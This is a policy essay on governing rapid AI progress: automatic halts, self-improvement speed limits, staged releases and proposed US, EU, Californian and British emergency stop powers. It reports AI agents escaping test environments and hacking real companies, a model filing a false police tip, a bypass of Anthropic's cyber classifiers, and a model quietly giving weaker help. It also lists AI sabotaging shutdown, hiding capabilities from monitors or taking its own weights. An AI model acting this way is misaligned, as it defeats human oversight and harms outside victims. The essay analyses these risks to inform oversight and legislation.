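Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the middle two. Competitors who agree to hold back products may be illegally restraining trade, even if their motive is safety, and a customer or smaller rival could sue. Separate decisions are legally safer but bring back the problem of who goes first. A legal requirement avoids both problems, since the companies are obeying a statute, but a legislature has to pass it. Lawmakers could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for safety pauses, with a time limit and a ban on discussing prices or customers, which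 would be a much shorter law than a full set of testing rules.

### Automatic halts and the rush to beat them

Anthropic's declaration in November left the consequence to its managers. Stock exchanges instead set the consequence in advance. Under US rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts do not apply late in the afternoon. Because the rules apply automatically, nobody can hesitate or lobby for an exception. In March 2020 the 7% rule stopped trading on four days, and each time the market reopened and the fall did not reach 13%.

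China introduced its first market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market hit both levels on the first day and again on January 7, within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the scheme that night. Traders who feared being locked in had rushed to sell before the halt, which pushed prices towards it, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. This was probably not the only cause of the falls, since investors were already worried about the economy and expected large shareholders to start selling. But the design made a rush more likely, because after the first halt only two percentage points separated traders from a full closure, compared with six points between the first two US levels.

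An AI threshold could cause a similar rush if developers can gain by acting before the obligation takes effect. A company that expects a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain capability level could publish them the week before. One that expects a halt to training could start its largest run early. Unlike a trader, a developer could also keep its measured capability below the threshold by testing less. Williams and Freund's point about the incentive not to declare a crossing suggests that testing less may be more common than rushing.

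Lawmakers can give companies less reason to rush by writing a rule that also covers models trained or released shortly before it takes effect. This doesn't help if a company has already published a model's weights, so restrictions on publishing weights have to start at a lower level of ability, when publication is still fairly harmless. Spacing the thresholds widely also helps, as it does in the US market.

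Automatic consequences are also riskier in AI than in share trading, because tests of AI models are often ambiguous and a mistaken halt to training could last for months. A share index is an exact, public number, and a mistaken 15-minute trading halt does little damage. A compromise is to start the safeguard automatically and let a person decide when to end it. For instance, a positive test could freeze any wider access to the model for two weeks unless a named official lifts the freeze and publishes the reasons. If officials were unsure or slow to act, the freeze would stay in place, whereas under a discretionary rule it would not start.

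### Speed limits and bans

Some rules apply whether or not anyone has detected a dangerous ability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After finishing a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

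The attraction is that the limit hardly affects slow progress and strongly restrains a runaway loop. Suppose that work on each new model can begin only when the wait is over:

| Time to build a model without a wait | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 50% |
| 60 days | 23% | 150% |
| 14 days | 100% | 643% |

A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four such cycles a year, however fast its AI became. In the earlier model of an intelligence explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last. A fixed wait would set a minimum for that time. The true effect would be smaller than in the table, because the previous AI model could continue doing research during the wait.

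Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a self-improvement loop would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would add 12 to 18 months. His objection is therefore much stronger against the experiment than against the law, although he wants development to stop altogether.

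The restriction would be hard to enforce whatever its length. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself which work qualifies. Much of that work also makes models more capable. A developer could also train one model continuously and claim that it was never finished, so the law would need to count major intermediate versions as new models. Embedded evaluators with access to complete logs could check which model did which work, but outsiders could not.

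A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence. The case for a ban is strongest if nobody can tell how close the danger is. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of a canyon, where slowing down is not enough. A ban would also apply to every company under US law at once, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it.

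The main objection is that other countries might continue. Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build such AI first and because its benefits would be large. As the head of an AI company he has a financial interest in that conclusion, but any ban without an international agreement would face this difficulty. The ban's wording is also hard to apply, because nobody has built a superintelligence and so there is no tested way to recognise one. Officials who waited until it existed would be too late. To enforce the ban they would have to prohibit something measurable that comes earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or research without human direction.

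## Releasing a model in stages

Staged deployment restricts who can use an existing model and with what safeguards, whereas a ban or a speed limit restricts what a developer may build. If a failure appears while only a few hundred people have access, the release can be stopped before it reaches hundreds of millions.

### Stages and gates

A model can pass through five stages, although developers often skip some of them and many never publish the weights of their best models.

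| Stage | Who has access | What the stage can reveal | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own AI agents | Failures in long, realistic work | Yes, but the work it has done remains |
| Outside testers | Government institutes, evaluators, hired red teams | Dangerous skills and weak safeguards | Yes |
| Vetted users | Selected organisations | Benefits and problems in real settings | Yes |
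| General access | Anyone with an account | Attacks and unexpected uses | Yes, but many customers lose a tool they rely on |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough computers | What people do once they can remove the safeguards | No |

Between two stages there is a gate, where someone decides whether the model may move on. A good gate needs five things:

- Entry criteria, which say what results let the model through. A developer that writes them after the tests can fit them to the results.
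- A limit on exposure, which caps the number of users and what the model may do for them. A model that only answers questions can do less damage than one that runs code on a company's servers.
- Monitoring that finds failures nobody reports.
- A minimum wait, at least as long as a failure usually takes to come to light. Anthropic took two months to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a two-week stage would have ended with a clean record.
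- A way back to the previous stage, which requires a working older model and a rule about which failures are serious enough to use it.

Gates sometimes stop a release despite commercial pressure. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

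### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the wait had helped, or that the full model had never been very dangerous. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. But in August, three months before OpenAI released the full model, two recent graduates published their own copy of it. OpenAI also couldn't undo any stage of the release, because each one consisted of publishing weights.

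### Four cases from 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, gave vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. About 50 partners took part at first, including more than 40 organisations beyond the main launch partners. After a month, most had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and the partners together had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

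On June 2 Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements first, which matters because every new partner adds another way for access to leak. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

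The restricted period lasted nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of cyber skills, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers repeatedly passed its requests to that model. This design lets a developer restrict access to one dangerous skill while releasing the rest of the model, but only as long as the classifiers work.

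Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way around the classifiers that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of this and issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models until it had dealt with the problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

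The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score such bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Rolling back a release requires a rule, and a developer could base that rule on the shared score by deciding in advance which scores lead to a withdrawal.

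The entry criteria for Fable 5 were less clear. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release, but it went ahead with a general release a week later. It had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and by its account the government's testers later found them extraordinarily strong. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders had no published standard for checking what had changed in that week.

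OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a much shorter restricted stage. Two White House offices asked the company to stagger the release so that the government could test the model's security, according to Quartz (2026). About 20 companies got access on June 26. The general release followed on July 9, according to Perez. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. Quartz also quotes a memo in which Altman described approval "customer by customer".

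OpenAI had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, according to the launch text quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. None of these accounts names a flaw found or fixed during the 13-day preview. They describe a limit on exposure and a wait, but no criteria for when the wait would end.

Anthropic's 14-day wait divides internal use of a new model into two stages. Staff may use the model for other work from the start, but may not use it to help improve its successors until the wait ends. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer. It is too recent for anyone to have learned much from it. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei does not say in his essay who, if anyone, will check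 that the company observes the wait.

A safeguard on the same kind of research had already gone wrong in June. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to recognise requests about developing frontier models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry (Willison, 2026), Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Hidden limits also make the evidence from each stage less reliable, because users cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from a restriction or a weak model.

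### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes 10,000 sessions with vetted users without a serious failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the standard way to find an upper limit is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became unlikely. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

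p ≈ 3 / n

If a model completes 10,000 sessions without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the model then goes on general release and handles 100 million sessions a day, a rate at that limit would produce 30,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million sessions without a failure.

A small sample of test runs can easily miss a rare failure. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was about 2 in 100,000, and a check of only 10,000 runs would have had roughly an 81% chance of missing all three.

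The same formula helps to set the limit on exposure. If the next stage has k times as many sessions as the developer has already seen without a failure, it could produce up to about 3 × k failures, or about 30 for a tenfold increase. A developer could go from 10,000 sessions to 100 million in four tenfold steps, risking about 30 failures at each step instead of 30,000 on the first day. Thirty failures may be acceptable if the model deletes a file each time, but not if it breaks into a hospital's computer systems.

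The limit also holds only if monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only one in ten, the limit rises tenfold, to 3 in 1,000. Failures also take time to surface, so four steps of one day each would fit the arithmetic but leave almost no time to notice any.

Even with perfect monitoring, the limit assumes that later sessions resemble earlier ones. Attackers break this assumption because they search for inputs that make a model fail, then reuse or share any they find. After the release, a prompt that no vetted user would write can account for thousands of sessions a day. Attackers can also retry. If a classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through with the Amazon technique is not detailed enough to help an attacker, but a different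 bypass could yield more.

New uses break the assumption even when users mean no harm. Customers connect a model to tools that its testers never had, or give it tasks that last for days. Ten thousand short conversations reveal little about the persistence that OpenAI found in a model when its staff used it on long tasks. At each gate, the developer should therefore check how the next group of users and their tasks differ from earlier ones, as well as how many sessions went well. Hired red teams can supply some of the missing attacks, but a few dozen specialists cannot try everything that millions of users will.

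### The head start for defenders

Vetted access is also meant to give defenders time with the model before attackers get it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were roughly four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, the head start would end in early August. Anthropic expected it to last longer, writing in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. The four-month figure describes general ability, so the gap in hacking skill could be larger or smaller.

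Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview early, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the model's lead over others was already small. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, a difference that could easily be luck. In June, two Chinese companies released strong open-weight models, although Krikorian concedes that this does not prove that they match Mythos.

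How well defenders used the time depends on how many flaws they repaired. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in open-source software by November 2, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after each project, and were still open. By these counts, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

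KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, argues that this reading is too harsh. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had answered the report, or 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported. Many reports were also only weeks old. Even so, about seven in eight reported flaws remained open nearly seven months after Glasswing began, and between September 8 and November 2 the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

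These figures leave out the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, where the programme probably did the most good. A company that owns its code can assign staff to fix it. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using an ordinary public model. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Many reports also waste the volunteers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability.

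VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also takes the small number of attacks as a sign of hype. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, since it is meant to get flaws repaired before attackers find them. The security expert Schneier makes a more useful complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, which is that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge its claims.

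Defenders' head start on each flaw is also getting shorter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same ones. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patches.

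Finding flaws faster does little for defenders if repairs are the bottleneck. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, suggest that companies voluntarily let the government test new models two or three weeks before release. If the tests showed a serious threat, a federal cybersecurity agency could pay for help for exposed organisations. The money would do more to speed up repairs than wider access to the model would, but two or three weeks would barely be enough for an average patch. Access is also limited. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the strongest defensive tools, but Glasswing had admitted or invited about 200 organisations by June.

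A lasting acceleration could remove defenders' head start. If all developers moved ten times faster, a four-month lag would shrink to about 12 days, less than the average time to patch a serious flaw. If only the leading company sped up, its lead over open-weight models would grow. Defenders would have more time, but the leading company would also have a much more capable model to itself.

### When the danger starts inside the company

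Internal use is the first stage and may already be dangerous, but most gates control access from outside. A thief who copies the weights during this stage skips every later gate. Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to protect the weights better, and Constantin reports that it has repaired over 18,000 security problems in the systems it uses internally. The count is a poor measure of their severity, but it suggests that a capable attacker might have had many weaknesses to exploit.

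A model can also cause harm before outside users have access to it. KTVU lists break-ins at real companies by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all during tests. Those involving Google's models happened in May, and Google disclosed them in September after a newspaper inquiry. An accidental internet connection during a test exposes outsiders to the model before the developer intended and without their agreement.

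In an intelligence explosion, the most dangerous use of a model might be to build its successor, which a company can do without releasing the model. Delaying public release can make this problem worse, because the company's internal capabilities can move further ahead of what outsiders have seen. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, but under its own rule it may use such a model for capabilities research after 14 days. Existing law requires little disclosure before public release.

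The remedy is to divide internal use into stages as well. A new model could begin with a few researchers in a closed environment, then help staff without being allowed to change anything itself, then work on the company's code, and only later contribute to new models. Even internal use can produce many failures. A thousand agents that each complete 100 tasks a day complete 100,000 in total, so a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30 failures a day. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to use a new frontier model internally, and that assessment could serve as the first gate.

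Reversing a model's internal release is harder than withdrawing it from customers, because switching the model off does not remove the code it wrote, the training data it produced or its influence on a successor. To undo that work, the company needs a record of everything the model touched. The complete logs that Anthropic's safety policy calls for could serve as that record if the model cannot access them.

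## Legal powers to order a stop

A staged release relies on the developer to hold back the next stage if there is a danger. If the developer carries on anyway, only someone with legal authority can order a stop, and few laws give anyone that authority. Perez surveyed 40 sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the 40 fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again.

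Whether a stop power helps in an abrupt jump depends on small differences in its wording. If officials can use it only after an accident, they will act too late to prevent some harms. A power that covers only public releases also leaves them unable to stop a company from using an unreleased model internally.

### US powers already in force

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. US rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Perez describes the order as unpublished and without a stated legal basis.

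The main limit of this power is that it depends on nationality. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone only because it could not sort its users by citizenship. A developer that could would be free to keep serving Americans. The order did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, so export controls can restrict what happens within a company, but American staff could keep using the models and running AI agents with them. A company has little chance of getting an order reversed quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies.

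The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden issued an order in 2023 that relied on it to require AI testing, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. The law has three main parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts, Title III pays for the production of critical goods, and Title VII lets the government gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier conclude that compulsory testing of AI models does not fit neatly into any of these. An order to stop fits even less well, since Congress wrote the law to make companies produce things. Officials might be able to use Title VII to learn about a model, but not to halt it.

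Ball and Frazier also dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934. They think courts would probably not let the government stretch either law to force US companies into a review system. They left export law off their shortlist, and the government used it five weeks later.

Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed in June 2026, did not give anyone the power to order a stop either. It calls for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Perez quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order's toughest provision directs the Attorney General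 to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which punishes attacks after they happen.

The Lawfare analysis nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the government has forced one company to withdraw models and persuaded another to stagger a release. Such pressure can work quickly, but it has no published trigger, time limit or appeal, so companies and the public cannot tell in advance when officials will use it.

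### The European Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had explicit power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Act sets no emergency timetable for these steps, and the Commission may hold talks with the provider first.

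The power may soon face its first real test. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) adds that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope.

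The lawyers' argument is serious because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could reply that a test which reached real companies was not exempt. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission may have a stronger argument that the developer had already put the model into service for its own use, the reading that Kwon and Casper favour for most internal models.

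Even if the Commission wins that argument, its orders cover only the European market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in California. The fine, however, is based on the developer's worldwide turnover.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their own systems and to use them when the Department of Homeland Security orders it. Officials would have no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency.

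The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such technology to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company whose first product became a great success in January could therefore stay outside the law until the following January. Established developers would probably qualify through their older models. Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so it could close some gaps itself.

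The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
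- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so the bill allows an earlier response than its name suggests. But officials could not act on a forecast, however well founded, because the incident must already have happened.

The fourth kind is very broad. It arguably covers an AI agent that sends a false tip to the police, since nobody intended that goal, but few people would want Homeland Security to shut down a model for that. The main protection is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Companies might have to be able to slow a model down, reduce its computing power, disable a single ability, return customers to an earlier version or shut the model off. None of the listed measures mentions training,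 so it is unclear whether the Secretary could halt a training run.

A company would have to carry out an order "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through audits or inspections. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a shutdown could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

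All four kinds of incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense because testers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a company that risked a shutdown order each time would test less. But the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new power. The government might answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the meaning of that phrase should be clear before an emergency. Congress could fix this by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test.

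The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the last weeks of the current session.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a second U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on the same day. Most of it concerns disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it also includes an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

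A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps to make or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The power is wider than the word "imminent" suggests, because the risk must be present or impending but the disaster itself may still be some way off.

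In an emergency, the Secretary would start by issuing a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and binds the company on delivery. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too close to allow time for it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

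The government also has a tight timetable. A company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A Secretary who misses that deadline cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only challenges claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that, a federal district court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The company would therefore have to obey a mistaken provisional order for up to 45 days unless it persuaded the Secretary to lift it.

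To make an order harder to evade, the bill also extends it to modified versions of the model and to later models that a developer trains substantially on the original's outputs. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and helps the developer to break it, which could include a data-centre company.

The compute threshold is a weaker point. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that figure but never lower it. As training became more efficient, this limit, like California's identical one, would miss a growing number of capable models, and the emergency power would not apply to them.

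Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not use export law for that purpose, although it could still cite a different ground. Section 8 could also conflict with the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a company under a Homeland Security order could argue that the order was really about an imminent catastrophe and that only the Commerce Department could issue it.

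The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, license outside assessors and advise on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many tasks this official's office would have and criticizes the bill for doing little to establish it. An order with a five-day margin would need experienced staff from the first day.

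Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible vote in December. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19, but the text had not appeared by November 26. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision would preserve state laws that give more protection. That might make the bill easier to support for Lieu, who rejects any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

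### Proposals in the Senate, California and Britain

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Like other rules tied to release, this power would not cover internal use.

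Both House bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what the party will do about AI. Its expected majorities of at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate are also too small to override a veto. Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

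California may act sooner. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he changed his mind in September, after the summer's hacking incidents, and asked state agencies how to require one. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends giving the state the power to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.

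According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passes. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Afterwards, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a backstop for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

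The report also recommends giving the state a separate power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. No federal bill with an emergency order contains this power. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials some idea of when to use the cap. All of this is advice, which legislators could turn into bills when they return on December 7. Xavier Becerra will soon succeed Newsom as governor.

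In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems if they posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. TechRound reports that operators would have to install the means to carry out such an order and take part in emergency exercises. They would get notice where possible and could go to the High Court. In May 2026, 11 MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not.

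This power applies to data centres, so it could cover a model that its developer had never released, provided the computers were in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, gives this as a reason to support it. Most frontier developers train their models outside Britain, so the same amendment would matter far more in the US.

### The powers side by side

| | US export controls, as used in June 2026 | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California (recommendation) |
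|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National security | Breach of duties or systemic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| Evidence | No published standard | Serious and substantiated concern, for measures against a risk | The Secretary's determination | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Compelling evidence |
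| Possible orders | No access for foreign nationals | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Anything from slowing to shutdown | Limits on development, deployment or internal use | Least restrictive measure, up to shutdown |
| When it binds | At once | After the Commission's procedure | As soon as practicable | On delivery | At once |
| Review | Very limited | EU Court of Justice | Secretary, then appeals court | Hearing, then district court | Court, which may suspend the order |
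| Expiry | None fixed | None fixed | None fixed | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | When the danger has passed |
| Penalty | Fines and prison | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison if wilful | For legislators to set |

Only the FRONTIER Act requires officials to justify an order again after a fixed period. Under California's version, ending an order depends on someone agreeing that the danger is over, which may be the point in dispute.

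The daily fines may not deter the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day with 15% of its revenue. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it $1.5 billion, as much as 75 days of that fine. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, but anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. That may deter managers more than a fine the company can treat as a business expense. A court would also have to issue an injunction once the government showed a violation.

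### A model that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer's researchers use an unreleased model every day, and one week it begins to speed up their work tenfold. The model does what they ask, hides nothing and has harmed nobody. If the buffer is 26 weeks of progress at today's pace, as in the earlier example, officials have about 18 days to act.

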